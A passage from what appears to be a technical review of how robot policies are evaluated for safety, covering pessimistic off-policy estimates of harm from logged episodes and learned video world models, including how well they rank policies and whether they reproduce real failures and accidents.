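A cautious developer can treat everything missing from the log as unsafe. *Improved Offline Contextual Bandits with Second-Order Bounds* (2025) contains the necessary step for problems with a single decision, which is to compute a lower limit on the opposite outcome, here the rate of safe outcomes, and subtract it from one. The result is an upper limit on the rate of harm.

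In the earlier log, an operator went around the vase in 80 of 100 episodes and passed close in 20, toppling it twice. A new target policy would go around in 40% of episodes, pass close in 50%, and reach over the vase in 10%, which the operator never did. The weights are 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 for going around and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for passing close.

- Counting the unsafe episodes gives (2 × 2.5)/100 = 5%.
- Counting the safe episodes gives (80 × 0.5 + 18 × 2.5)/100 = 85%, so up to 15% could be unsafe.

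The ten-point difference comes from the reach over the vase, about which the log contains no information. The first figure is implicitly calculated as if the reach were harmless, and the second as if it always caused harm. Both are also subject to sampling error. The second is clearly the right one to use for a release decision, but it can be useless in practice, because a policy that reaches over the vase in 40% of episodes could never get a limit below 40%, even if every reach were safe. The calculation also requires the operator's probabilities.

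Methods that learn a distribution of returns can be made pessimistic in a similar way. *Distorted Distributional Policy Evaluation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that the uncertainty at a given return depends on both the number of samples and how densely the data fill that part of the distribution. It therefore argues against uniform pessimism. Rare, severe accidents lie where data are thinnest, so their estimates would need a large correction.

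The customer's kitchen may also differ from the lab. *Reliable Off-policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Gao and Zha, 2020) computes the worst result over all environments within a chosen distance of the recorded one. Its theory assumes a finite number of situations and actions, all of which occur under the behaviour policy, and camera images don't meet that assumption. Chandak and colleagues offer a simpler method. If the curve F in the kitchen differs from the lab's by at most one percentage point anywhere, the developer widens the staircases by one point. With a maximum cost of 100, this alone can raise the upper limit on CVaR by 20. Both methods require someone to decide how different the new environment might be, which can't be determined from the log.

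### Recording failures on purpose

The simulated tests got their coverage from random actions. Le and colleagues added random wrong turns to the route through the grid, and Huang and colleagues mixed the target policy with a completely random one. A real arm that collected data this way next to a vase would occasionally shove the vase.

Recording more close passes does make the estimate more precise. With the operator's 20 close passes, the estimated toppling rate for a policy that passes close in 60% of episodes is 6%, with a standard error of about 4.2 percentage points. If the operator deliberately passed close in 50 episodes, each would have a weight of 1.2 instead of 3, and the standard error would fall to about 2.6 points. The lab would expect to topple five vases instead of two, which is acceptable with cheap props but would be unacceptable with a human hand in place of the vase.

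A much less expensive option is for labs to stop discarding failed episodes and to record which action led to each failure. *Coverage Cliffs in Off-Policy Quantile Certification* (2026) shows that discarding these actions weakens the limit one can prove, and that restoring them can change a deployment decision. Developers could also add simulated accidents. *PERRY* (2025) proposes two ways to compute confidence intervals from real and synthetic data together. But real data that contain no accidents cannot show whether the simulated ones are realistic.

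### Refusing to give a number

Sometimes an evaluation should give no estimate. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review, says that a wide confidence interval means the data do not support a confident claim about the policy. Withholding an estimate has a drawback, because developers most want to learn about the policies that behave most differently from the log. They would have to go back to testing those policies in a simulator or in cautious trials on the robot.

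It is also hard to know when to refuse to give an estimate. If the behaviour probabilities are known, an average importance weight well below 1 is a warning. This check isn't available with human demonstrations and FQE. A developer could measure how far the policy's actions are from the nearest recorded ones, but no theorem connects that distance to the risk of breaking something.

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have estimated a safety cost or a CVaR from the logs of a real robot arm and compared it with what the arm then did. The closest work, such as Deng and colleagues' block-stacking test, concerns task success rather than harm. *ALOE* (2026) applies off-policy evaluation to single actions in four real tasks, including folding laundry and assembling phones. It uses the results to improve policy training and does not report a rate of harm.

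A first test could use existing simulation data, so it would not have to break anything. Fan and colleagues recorded forces and object positions while 24 policies attempted simulated tasks. Researchers could estimate each policy's unsafe rate from the other policies' episodes on the same tasks, then compare that estimate with the rate in the policy's own episodes.

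## How does a learned world model replace the real scene, and how well does it rank policies?

Estimates from a log work only where the log contains behaviour similar to what the new policy will do. A world model learns from the same kind of recordings but can generate camera images for movements that nobody recorded, and the policy acts on those images. In published tests, world models usually rank policies in nearly the right order, at least when the policies' success rates are far apart. The predicted success rates are often wrong by ten percentage points or more. All these tests measured task success or progress, not harm.

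### One generated rollout

Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Ctrl-World*, built a world model for a Franka arm with two cameras beside the table and one on the wrist. With the mug and the vase, it would work like this:

1. Somebody photographs the real scene with all three cameras and records the arm's position.
2. The policy receives the images and the instruction, and outputs an action chunk of 15 commands, enough for one second.
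3. A program converts the commands into the gripper positions they should produce.
4. The world model receives these positions, the current images and seven earlier frames taken one to two seconds apart. It generates the next second of video for all three cameras.
5. The last generated images go back to the policy, which outputs its next chunk. An episode of 20 seconds takes 20 such rounds.
6. A judge watches the video and decides whether the mug is standing on the shelf.

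The estimated success rate is the share of rollouts that the judge accepts. To estimate an unsafe rate, the judge would instead have to check for unsafe outcomes, such as a toppled vase.

After the first photograph, the policy receives only images generated by the world model. If the generated mug is a centimetre too far to the left after three seconds, that error affects all later images and actions.

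For policies that also need the arm's joint positions, *RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye and colleagues, 2026) calculates them by adding up the joint movements that the policy commands. This keeps positions and images consistent, but it assumes that the arm always moves as commanded. A real arm that hits the shelf slows down or stops, but the calculated positions keep changing as if it had not hit anything.

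RoboWorld gives the instruction to the policy but not to the world model. This seems sensible, because a video generator given the task might show the mug arriving on the shelf whatever the arm did. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does give its world model a task description.

### Turning a video generator into a world model

Most of these systems start from a model that generates ordinary video by diffusion. An encoder compresses each frame into a smaller grid of numbers, x. During training, a program blends x with random noise ε. In RoboWorld the blend is

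xₜ = t · ε + (1 − t) · x

so at t = 0 the frame is intact and at t = 1 only noise is left. The network has to recover the original frame from the blend, and its loss is the squared difference between the two. To generate a new video, it starts from pure noise and removes the noise in steps. RoboWorld needs four steps, and older models often use 50.

A general video model follows a text prompt or continues a photograph, but it needs fine-tuning to take robot commands, here given as gripper positions. During fine-tuning, the model is trained to predict the next frames from the earlier frames and the gripper positions, and it learns to follow the positions because they improve its predictions. Guo and colleagues started with Stable Video Diffusion, an open model with 1.5 billion parameters, and added a small network for the commands. They trained it for two to three days on 16 H100 processors,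 using 95,599 recordings from DROID, a collection made with the same type of arm in 564 scenes. About 19,000 of these recordings show failed attempts, which Guo and colleagues consider crucial for simulating a wide range of outcomes.

The squared error gives all parts of an image about equal weight. In Guo and colleagues' images of 192 by 320 pixels, a vase 10 pixels wide and 25 high covers 0.4% of the area. Drawing the vase wrongly therefore adds very little to the error, although it may be the only part of the image that matters to a safety evaluator.

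The way commands enter the network also affects accuracy. Ma and colleagues, at GigaAI and Tsinghua University, trained one small video model in several ways and scored from 0 to 1 how closely the generated arm followed its recorded path. The score was 0.16 without commands. It was still 0.16 when they fed the commands in through cross-attention, the mechanism video models commonly use for text prompts, but rose to 0.35 when they drew the planned gripper position as an image, lined up with the camera picture, and stacked it onto the noisy frame. Ctrl-World and RoboWorld both use forms of cross-attention that tie each command to its own frame, so the result may not apply to every design.

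### Google DeepMind's test with Veo

*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, by Choromanski and colleagues, reports the most thorough comparison with a real robot. They fine-tuned Google's video model Veo 2 on a large set of robot recordings. Given the images from all four cameras, tiled into one picture, and the future positions of the two arms, the model generates all four views together.

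The researchers evaluated eight versions of a Gemini Robotics policy on five tasks, such as putting a brown bar into the top pocket of a lunch bag. They moved the objects around and varied the instructions by rephrasing them, adding typos, translating them into another language, or making them more or less specific. This gave 80 combinations of scene and instruction. Each generated episode started from the real robot's first camera images and lasted eight seconds, and people marked it as a success or failure. The study, including the edited scenes described below, used more than 1,600 trials on the real robot.

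For the ordinary scenes, the ranking was accurate and predicted success correlated strongly with real success, although the predicted rates were too low. Choromanski and colleagues list contact with small objects as a remaining weakness, and in one of their examples a new object spontaneously appears while the gripper is handling another. The episodes were also short, so the video would end before an arm that needs 20 seconds to shelve a mug had finished.

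Their other test is more relevant to safety, because it concerns scenes that the policy has not met before. An image editor changes the photograph from the overhead camera, for example by adding a pink brush. Another fine-tuned copy of Veo 2 then generates the views that the other three cameras would have of the changed scene, and the rollout proceeds as before. There were four kinds of change:

- a coloured cloth on the table
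- a small soft toy as a distraction
- a large soft toy as a distraction
- an unfamiliar object that the robot had to pick up

The team then rebuilt the edited scenes with real objects and ran the policies in them. For the policy that did best in ordinary scenes, the world model predicted that the toys would lower its success rate least, the cloth more, and the unfamiliar object most. The real results largely matched these predictions, with a correlation of 0.86 and a mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) of 0.06. Reversing the order of two of the four success rates would give that MMRV if the real rates were 12 points apart. The correlation is weak evidence by itself, since four unrelated pairs of numbers would have a correlation above 0.86 about one time in fourteen. Here too, the predicted rates were lower than the real ones.

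Choromanski and colleagues also compared five policies under each kind of change. Predicted and real success agreed well for the cloth and the toys. With unfamiliar objects, all five policies did badly, so there was little difference to predict. The videos were still useful because they showed how a policy failed. When told to put the pink brush in a bowl, it reached for a banana, which it knew from training. The team used the same editing method to search for dangerous behaviour.

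Jeon and colleagues edited photographs of real test scenes to look like a spacecraft, a mine tunnel or an operating room. They scored eight policies in these surroundings with a world model, and the scores had a correlation of 0.97 with a leaderboard from real robots in ordinary rooms. They conclude that the method could support safe evaluation before a robot goes to such places. But nobody ran the policies in a mine or an operating room, so the result shows only that the ranking inside the world model hardly changed when the background did. The ranking might change a great deal in a real mine.

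### What the main designs try to fix

Early world models usually covered a single task. Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025), in *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, argued that one model could serve for all tasks, because there is only one physical world. They trained theirs, later named WorldGym, on recordings from nine types of robot and on simulated episodes, and used the language model GPT-4o as the judge. Its ranking of the policies matched the LIBERO simulator's, but it underestimated the policy that had supplied some of its training episodes and overestimated policies whose actions were less familiar. A developer evaluating a new policy would therefore get an estimate that is too favourable.

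A side view may not show whether the gripper's fingers are around a mug's handle or just in front of it, and a model that generates only this view can show an object jumping into the gripper without contact. Guo and colleagues reduced such errors by generating all camera views together. For the wrist camera, this raised the pixel agreement with real video from 15.9 to 19.2 decibels (higher is better). They also state that their model ranks policies accurately.

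Jeon and colleagues focused on errors that build up over time. A world model is usually trained to continue real frames, but in use it has to continue its own, which are slightly wrong. Training it on its own output could reduce these errors, but it creates another problem. Suppose the generated gripper has drifted to just beside the mug, and the next recorded command closes the fingers. In the recording, the mug was between the fingers and rose with them. The model would then learn that closing the gripper next to a mug lifts it.

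During training, RoboWorld adds noise to the real earlier frames and has the network remove some of it, so the frames contain the network's typical errors but stay close to the recording. Some of the time, it uses the noisy frames without this denoising. Leaving out either kind of frame made the generated wrist-camera video less realistic.

The method is also faster than testing on a real arm. Jeon and colleagues generated 4,186 rollouts of 30 seconds each in about 100 hours on one H100 processor. The same number on a real arm would take about 283 hours at the manual rate that Sandhu and colleagues measured.

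RoboWorld also has its judge score each episode from 0 to 5, whereas WorldGym and WorldEval record only whether the task succeeded. Under their scoring, a policy fails if an error in the video makes the mug vanish. RoboWorld's judge gives 5 points for a completed task, and still gives 4 if the video breaks down after the robot has begun handling the right object. The judge assesses progress from the two fixed cameras and uses the wrist camera only to detect faults in the video.

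Across the eight policies, this score had a correlation of 0.989 with RoboArena's real-robot leaderboard, compared with 0.901 for plain success rates. When Gemini 2.5 Flash replaced GPT-4o as the judge, both correlations fell, to 0.944 and 0.876, so the choice of judge has some influence but doesn't explain the result.

Partial credit is reasonable for ranking policies by competence, but it would not work for harm. If the video breaks down just as the gripper touches a vase, nobody can tell whether the vase would have fallen, so it makes no sense to score the episode as partly safe.

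*Learning What Actions Change* (2026) adds training to two existing world models to make the generated scene respond more faithfully to the commands. On DROID, the correlation between generated and real success rates rose from 0.47 to 0.79 for one model and from 0.43 to 0.58 for the other.

### How close is the agreement?

Several other papers report results for their own world models. *ProWorld* (2026) and *DreamFAR* (2026) compare theirs with real robots, while *PrimeSim* (2026) compares its model with the LIBERO simulator. *Inertial Video World Models* (2026) takes its real success rates from the trials that Li, Hsu and colleagues ran for SIMPLER.

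*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) and *Skeleton-Grounded Latent Action Model for Robot World Models* (2026) use an easier test. They give the world model the actions that each policy took in a real trial and check whether the generated video ends the same way as the trial. The policy never reacts to a generated image, so the test cannot show whether errors in the images would mislead it. The test also requires a policy that has already run on the robot.

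| World model | Reference | Points compared | Rollout | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jeon and colleagues | Real-robot leaderboard | 8 policies | Closed loop | 0.989 with partial credit, 0.901 with success rates |
| *ProWorld* | Real robots | 12 policy–task pairs | Closed loop | 0.95 |
| *DreamFAR* | Real robot, task progress | 6 policy–task pairs | Closed loop | 0.71 |
| *Inertial Video World Models* | Earlier real trials | 4 policy versions | Closed loop | 0.99, calculated from the published rates |
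| *PrimeSim* | LIBERO simulator | 8 policies | Closed loop | 0.99 |
| *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* | Real robots | 6 policies | Replayed actions | 0.983 |
| *Skeleton-Grounded Latent Action Model for Robot World Models* | Real robots | 7 policies | Replayed actions | 0.61 |

The high figures partly reflect how different the policies were. PrimeSim's eight policies had success rates between 29% and 85% in the simulator. The four versions in *Inertial Video World Models* came from different stages of training, and their real success rates ranged from 0% to 87%. Ranking such different policies is much easier than ranking two that succeed in 80% and 83% of episodes, which is closer to what developers often need.

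### Right order, wrong rates

The four versions in *Inertial Video World Models* had to open and close drawers:

| Stage of training | Real success (%) | Predicted success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest | 0.0 | 13.9 |
| Second | 63.0 | 55.6 |
| Third | 79.7 | 58.3 |
| Final | 87.1 | 69.4 |

The order is perfect, but the average gap is 15 points. The world model gives the worst version too much credit and the others too little. ProWorld has the same tendency. The straight line that best fits its results is

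predicted rate = 0.82 × real rate + 10.5 points

so on average, a policy that never succeeds would get about 10%, and one that always succeeds about 92%.

Simple mistakes about single episodes could produce such a line. Suppose a share a of real failures look like successes in the generated video, and a share b of real successes look like failures. If R is the real success rate, the predicted rate S is

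S = a · (1 − R) + (1 − b) · R = a + (1 − a − b) · R

For ProWorld's line, a would be about 10% and b about 7%. If both shares were the same for every policy, the correlation would be 1 even if many episodes were wrong. But the error depends on the policy, as it does with physics simulators. Quevedo and colleagues found that the error varies with how familiar the policy's actions are.

Errors of this size matter much more for estimating rare harm than for estimating success. Suppose a world model shows a vase toppling in 10% of the episodes where it would really stay upright, and misses 10% of the real accidents. A policy that topples the vase in 1% of episodes would get an estimate of 10.8%, and one that topples it in 2% would get 11.6%. In both cases, more than 80% of the predicted accidents would be false. A world model that seldom shows accidents would instead underestimate the risk, which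 is worse for a release decision. None of these papers measures how often its world model shows false accidents or misses real ones.

Better training can reduce the gap. PrimeSim's predictions were off by 2.8 points on average, whereas a general video model fine-tuned for the same test underestimated the three best policies by 12 to 18 points. *DreamTrue* (2026) reduced its average error from 12.9 to 7.1 points, mainly because its model stopped showing completed tasks after failed grasps. Both compared their predictions with a simulator's results, and *DreamTrue* replayed supplied actions, so real scenes would probably be harder to predict.

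A small gap can also be misleading. In *Skeleton-Grounded Latent Action Model for Robot World Models*, the comparison model Cosmos-Predict2.5 was off by 7.6 points on average, yet it reproduced none of the successful episodes. The published percentages imply that only 9 of the 105 real episodes succeeded, so a model that nearly always showed failure would still have a small average error. The paper's own model reproduced three of the nine.

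### What makes a world model a good evaluator?

Ma and colleagues studied this question on a larger scale with WMBench, a benchmark containing 2,989 recordings of eight tasks, about half from human operators and half from policies. More than 100 teams entered world models in a public challenge based on it. Ma and colleagues chained 324,000 segments generated by these models into complete episodes of about 20 to 30 segments each, which makes roughly 11,000 to 16,000 episodes. People then scored each episode from 0 to 3 by comparing it with the real one.

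Ma and colleagues conclude that consistency over long episodes and faithful response to actions matter more than short-term visual realism. The best evidence is that good-looking video deteriorates quickly. When they had several models generate 40 seconds of video, Stable Video Diffusion's pixel agreement fell from 14.1 decibels in the first eight seconds, about the same as the other general models, to 6.9 in the last eight. The world models that Deng and colleagues tested likewise had their largest errors on the longest LIBERO tasks. In the 40-second test, adding a memory to a small model raised the agreement in the last eight seconds from 13.4 to 17.4. The memory always keeps the first frame, along with a selection of recent and older ones, so that the scene's appearance stays consistent.

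Some common measures of video quality correlated negatively with the human scores. Background stability, for example, had a correlation of −0.45. A video in which nothing moves has a perfectly stable background, even though it shows none of the commanded motion.

However, the human scores support the conclusion only in part. The group of measures with the highest correlation was visual fidelity, at 0.78. This is partly a result of how the scoring works:

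| Outcome in the video | Good picture quality | Poor picture quality |
|---|---|---|
| Same as in reality | 3 | 2 |
| Different from reality | 1 | 0 |

A world model that always predicts the right outcome but produces ugly video averages 2 points, the same as one that produces beautiful video but gets half the outcomes wrong. The score doesn't reflect that the first model is clearly more useful to a developer who wants to know whether a policy will succeed.

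GigaAI's headline figure is that GigaWorld-1 beats Wan 2.2, the best general-purpose video model in the comparison, by 14.9%. This figure averages six measures of the generated video, including picture quality and aesthetic appeal. It does not compare success rates, although the paper describes it as a gain in alignment with real evaluation. In a separate closed-loop test, GigaWorld-1's predicted success rates were closer to the real ones than those of three models from the challenge, which often overestimated success. This result is more relevant, although GigaAI tested its own model on its own benchmark.

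Independent tests would help, because a world model's agreement with reality can vary widely between tests. ProWorld's developers tested Ctrl-World on their own robots and tasks and found a correlation of only 0.33. This does not refute Guo and colleagues' claim, because ProWorld's developers had an interest in a low figure for a rival and Ctrl-World had learned from different recordings. Still, a developer can't assume the published agreement will hold at another station.

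How accurately a world model evaluates policies also depends on the task. *Physical Canvas* (2026) added information about the physical state to its world model's training, and the average correlation with real success over four tasks rose from 0.60 to 0.89. Most of the gain came from handling test tubes and blocks. The correlation hardly rose for a Rubik's Cube, where agreement was already high. *WorldFailBench* (2026) compared six world models on two tasks for a real G1 robot, sweeping up trash and collecting clothes, with four policy versions for each. The most accurate world model varied with the task and with what the benchmark measured.

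## Do world models show the failures that would really happen?

A world model can predict a policy's success rate fairly accurately and still show failures that differ from the real ones. This matters little to a developer who only wants the most competent policy, but somebody judging safety needs to see the accidents that would actually happen. World models sometimes show success where the policy would really fail, and sometimes show failures that would never occur. Which error is more common depends on the model, the policy and the task. The comparisons with real or simulated episodes all concern failure to complete a task, and none tests whether the harm a world model shows matches real harm.

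### How a missed grasp becomes a completed one

If a gripper closes a centimetre in front of a mug's handle and then rises, the mug stays on the table. A world model has to predict this from the current images and the gripper's planned path. In its training recordings, when a gripper closed next to a mug and went up, the mug nearly always rose too, because operators rarely miss and labs often discard failed attempts. The visible difference between a grasp and a miss is also small. In an image 320 pixels wide that shows a metre of table, one centimetre is about three pixels. A model that follows its recordings therefore tends to predict that the mug rises, and *DreamTrue* describes this error.

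In a closed loop, the policy then receives images of a mug in its gripper, carries it to the shelf and sets it down. The real arm might have tried again and knocked the mug over, but the generated episode doesn't include a second attempt.

The vase may also stay upright in the video when it should fall, because robot recordings contain many grippers passing upright objects and few objects toppling. If a world model shows 60% of unsafe endings as safe and adds no false accidents, a true unsafe rate of 5% would appear as 0.4 × 5% = 2%. A developer whose limit is 3% would then release the policy even though its true rate is above the limit.

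The 60% is an assumption, but for task failure there is a measurement. DreamTrue's developers recorded 240 episodes in RoboTwin, a simulator of two-armed robots, and replayed the actions in their own world model and in Ctrl-World, the model by Guo and colleagues. People then judged the videos:

| | Ctrl-World | DreamTrue |
|---|---|---|
| Real failures shown as successes | 26 of 144 (18%) | 12 of 144 (8%) |
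| Real successes shown as failures | 13 of 96 (14%) | 11 of 96 (11%) |
| Resulting error in the overall success rate | +5.4 points | +0.4 points |

"Real" here means what happened in the simulator. In DreamTrue, 23 of 240 episodes ended wrongly, but the overall success rate is almost exactly right because false successes and false failures nearly cancel. Errors about accidents could cancel too. If a world model misses 60% of the accidents in the vase example but shows an accident in about 3% of the safe episodes, the accident rate still comes out at 5%. A developer would see the correct rate, but most of the accidents they studied would be ones that didn't happen in the simulator.

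### WorldFailBench

*WorldFailBench* looks past the overall rate. Its developers ran the same policies in a reference environment and in world models, starting from the same images and instructions, and compared how the policies failed. The seven world models were Ctrl-World, Cosmos-Predict-2.5, DreamDojo, GE-Sim 2.0, A2World, DW05 and BWM. The developers first trained each one further, for 60,000 steps, on expert recordings from the platform in question. There were three platforms:

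- RoboTwin, with 20 tasks, five policies and 5,000 reference episodes.
- LIBERO, with ten tasks, three versions of π0.5 and 1,500 reference episodes.
- A real G1 humanoid, with two tasks, four policy versions for each and 400 reference episodes.

BWM ran only on RoboTwin. The benchmark asks three questions about failures.

**Why did the policy fail?** Two experts labelled each failed episode as a planning failure, such as reaching for the wrong object, or an execution failure, such as dropping the right one. Suppose a policy has planning failures in 10% of reference episodes and execution failures in 30%, but the world model shows 25% and 20%. The errors are 15 and 10 percentage points, and the score is their average, 12.5.

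The experts also marked the earliest stage that decided the failure, such as the grasp or the placement. The score adds up the errors in failure frequency at each stage, so it can reach 200 points.

To test whether the world models show which changes to the scene make the policy fail, the developers moved, turned or resized one object in small steps in the two simulators. For each simulator, they kept 60 pairs of neighbouring conditions where the policy's success rate differed by at least 30 percentage points. They then measured the success rates again with new episodes, and ran the policy ten times in each world model under both conditions of each pair.

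Some disagreement is unavoidable, because a policy doesn't do exactly the same thing twice. The developers therefore also ran the policies again in the simulators and compared the two sets of results. The table gives the range across world models, with the result of the simulator rerun in brackets:

| | RoboTwin | LIBERO | G1 humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in failure types (points) | 15.9–33.5 (6.1) | 27.1–38.1 (4.5) | 9.2–23.6 |
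| Total error in failure stages (points) | 63–82 (9) | 74–99 (11) | 34–83 |
| Correlation of stage frequencies across policies | −0.12 to 0.10 (0.90) | −0.27 to 0.23 (0.68) | −0.25 to 0.48 |
| Scene changes with the right direction | 26–76% (95–100%) | 0–17.5% (85–95%) | not tested |

On RoboTwin, the world models barely predict the stages at which one policy fails more often than another. DW05 had the best correlation with real success rates, at 0.60, but its correlation for failure stages was 0.05. In a task that involves arranging blocks by size, the policy FastWAM failed while grasping the small block in 66% of reference episodes and while placing a block in 16%. In DreamDojo, those rates were 6% and 46%. In a kitchen, the stage of failure could determine whether the robot breaks anything, because it may grasp an object well away from a vase but place it right next to one.

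Across the seven world models, the success-rate correlations range from −0.31 to 0.60, far below the figures above 0.9 that several developers report for their own models. The policies differed enough to be ranked, since the simulator rerun reached a correlation of 0.94. One reason for the low correlations may be that the policies and world models received only one camera view, whereas Ctrl-World, for instance, normally generates three. The results describe complete systems under these conditions, and some of them might do better in a multi-camera test.

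The most worrying result for safety came from the tests of scene changes. In 400 of 420 comparisons on RoboTwin (95.2%), the world model understated how much the success rate changed. In one case, turning a bottle by a further 20 degrees cut a policy's actual success rate from 100% to 0%, but four world models predicted an increase, one predicted no change, and two predicted a drop of only 20 points. The comparisons aren't independent, because the seven models share the same 60 pairs, but the pattern is still clear.

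WorldFailBench correctly concludes that such errors can make a policy look more robust than it is. But the 95.2% is not by itself evidence of optimism, because a model that shows failure under every condition also understates the change. This happened on LIBERO. When a book was turned from 40 to 50 degrees, a policy's actual success rate fell from 100% to 70%, while DreamDojo, DW05 and GE-Sim predicted 0% at both angles. In another LIBERO task, three policies failed to grasp a can of soup in 18%, 36% and 26% of reference episodes, but DreamDojo showed this failure in 98–100% of episodes for all three.

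The humanoid results are better. GE-Sim and A2World were off by about nine points on failure types. This may not be far above chance variation, since simulator reruns with the same number of episodes differed by 4.5 to 6.1 points. However, the best model changed with the task. A2World had the highest correlations across policies for both types and stages of failure (0.51 and 0.47) when the robot swept up trash, but its correlations were −0.21 and 0.05 when the robot collected clothes. Such correlations are unstable with only four policy versions per task.

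### Too optimistic or too pessimistic?

If training on successes always led to repaired failures, every world model would be too optimistic, and a developer could correct for it. The evidence is mixed:

| Study | What it compared | Direction of the error |
|---|---|---|
| Choromanski and colleagues | Veo and a real robot | Success too low |
| Quevedo and colleagues | WorldGym and a simulator | Too low for a policy with familiar actions, too high for less familiar ones |
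| *ProWorld* | Its own model and real robots | Too high for weak policies, too low for strong ones |
| *DreamTrue* | Ctrl-World and a simulator | Too high, most clearly for weak policies |
| *WorldFailBench* | DreamDojo and others on LIBERO | Far too low in the published examples |

*Persistent Robot World Models* (Bardhan, Drozdik and colleagues, 2026) also found world models to be optimistic. The tasks were easier in both models tested, Ctrl-World and the paper's own improved version of it, than on the real robot. The comparison covered three policies on three tasks, such as putting a banana in a box, with five real and eleven generated rollouts for each combination.

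Part of the disagreement could come from how good the tested policies are. The line fitted to ProWorld's results overestimates success for policies that really succeed in less than about 58% of episodes, and underestimates it for better ones. The same world model would therefore look optimistic to a lab with weak policies and pessimistic to a lab with strong ones. Policy quality doesn't explain all of the disagreement, because the line fitted to Ctrl-World's results in DreamTrue's test lies above the real success rates throughout.

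Another part probably comes from errors that build up as a world model predicts new images from its own earlier ones. Bardhan and colleagues found that within seconds a cup can lose its shape or the arm can leave its commanded path. If the judge counts a misshapen cup as a failed task, or if the policy misses a cup that has drifted, the predicted success rate falls. A world model can therefore show failures as successes early in an episode and successes as failures later on, which would make short, simple tasks look too easy and long ones too hard.

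Results also depend on how the test is run. Bardhan and colleagues gave partial credit for steps such as reaching and lifting, which a generated video may show correctly even if it could never show the whole task. DreamTrue's test replayed actions, whereas in WorldFailBench the policies reacted to generated images from a single camera. When WorldFailBench's developers let 3,500 failed RoboTwin episodes run longer, only 17 succeeded, so lack of time does not explain the failures.

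These explanations are plausible, but no study has varied one factor at a time. Until one does, a developer can't assume that a world model errs on the safe side just because it predicted too little success elsewhere. A model that underpredicts success can also underpredict harm. If the mug dissolves halfway to the shelf in the model's prediction, the task fails, but the arm never gets near the vase it might have hit in reality.

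### Can better training fix it?

One remedy is to train world models on failures, but collecting failures for every robot and task is slow, and collecting failures that break things is expensive. Ctrl-World was trained partly on failed attempts, yet it still showed 18% of the failures in DreamTrue's test as successes. However, that test used a two-armed robot, not the arm used in those attempts.

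Bardhan and colleagues tried to stop Ctrl-World's video from degrading by training the model on its own output. The model first generates up to nine pieces of video, each building on the last, so that typical errors accumulate. It then generates 16 alternative continuations from that point. A program compares these with the real recording and adjusts the model towards the closest matches. In rollouts of about 11 seconds, people preferred the retrained model's video to the original's in 80% of comparisons. The correlation with real task progress rose only from 0.80 to 0.82, and the retrained model still made the tasks easier than they really are. This fits the training method, which rewarded images that looked like the recording and did not check the physics.

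DreamTrue's developers used counterfactual training, which needs no new recordings:

1. Take a recorded movement and shift its final gripper position, so that the gripper may now miss the object.
2. Let the world model generate videos of the altered movement.
3. Have a vision-language model estimate the probability of visible faults, such as an object that rises without being held.
4. Adjust the world model towards videos with fewer faults.

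There is no real video of the altered movement to compare with, so the method relies on its third step, the fault detector. The developers trained it on 31,600 videos, mostly generated, that people had labelled. On held-out videos, it was right about faults in the interaction between robot and object 83% of the time.

Three people checked 160 altered movements without knowing which model had made which video. They found faulty interactions in 48.1% of videos before the counterfactual training and in 6.3% after it. DreamTrue also had a lower average error in success rates than Ctrl-World (7.08 points, compared with 12.92), but the two are different world models, so this comparison doesn't show how much the counterfactual training contributed.

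The method penalises what looks impossible, so it can miss safety-relevant errors that look normal, such as a vase staying upright after a hard knock. DreamTrue warns that its system may reward plausible but physically wrong interactions when the view is limited. GE-Sim illustrates the difference between plausible and correct. Only 7.5% of its videos had faulty interactions in DreamTrue's test, but its failure types on LIBERO were off by 34 points in WorldFailBench. The two tests used different robots and scenes, so this comparison is only suggestive.

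*Physical Canvas* comes closer to addressing the problem because it trains its world model on outcomes. Its developers first trained a small classifier on real recordings to tell whether the task in an image is complete. They then apply it to a generated image and the real image from the same moment, and penalise the world model if the results differ. The penalty is the same whether the model shows a success where the real attempt failed or a failure where it succeeded. The developers attribute the rise in correlation from 0.60 to 0.89 to this training. In principle, a classifier for "the vase is standing" could replace the one for task completion, but the recordings would have to include some fallen vases.

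The same world model also predicts touch. The robots carry optical touch sensors, which photograph a soft surface as it deforms, and the model generates these pictures alongside the camera images. A slipping object can be easier to recognise in the touch pictures than in a camera view. The reported rise in correlation comes from the outcome training, so it is not evidence that predicting touch helps.

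Touch pictures are also the closest any of these systems comes to representing contact force, which ordinary video does not show. A gripper pressing against a cupboard door looks much the same at 20 newtons as at 200. Brief blows may not appear in the video at all. In Fan and colleagues' simulated episodes, forces above the limit typically lasted 50 to 200 milliseconds. Several of the models in WorldFailBench generate only one image every 200 milliseconds, so a blow can begin and end between two images. A touch sensor on the fingers would also miss a blow if the elbow hit the door.

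### When the instruction is unsafe

Some video models take a photograph and a written instruction, rather than robot actions, and generate a video of a robot carrying out the instruction. *RoboTrustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven such models on 1,207 pairs of images and instructions. The images come from real robot recordings. Some instructions are ordinary, some are impossible in the scene shown, and 101 are dangerous, asking the robot to damage its surroundings or attack a person.

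People scored a sample of the videos from 1 to 5 for how well the model suppressed the dangerous behaviour. Kling-v2.6, the best model overall, got the lowest score in nine of ten videos about damage and five of ten about attacks. Veo-3.1-Fast did somewhat better, getting the lowest score in five videos about damage and three about attacks. In one of Kling's videos, the robot picks up a racket and swings it at a person.

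Li and colleagues count this as untrustworthy, which makes sense if the videos will be used to train robots. But a world model used to judge a policy must show the harm the policy's actions would cause, such as a racket hitting somebody in the face. A model that learned to soften such scenes would systematically replace unsafe outcomes with safer ones. Developers who build a world model for safety tests on top of a commercial video generator should therefore check whether the generator's safety training has made it less likely to show harm.

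The impossible instructions are more informative about repair. When told to move a white cup that was not in the picture, two models added one to the video. Kling's average score for completing the task, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.84 for ordinary instructions and still 0.73 for impossible ones. These models received no actions as input, so the finding does not directly apply to world models that do. But some of those, including DreamTrue and GigaWorld-1, receive the instruction as well as the actions, and the instruction might make the video more likely to show a completed task. One could test this by generating the same movement twice, once with the true instruction and once with a false one, and comparing the endings.

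### Errors by the judge

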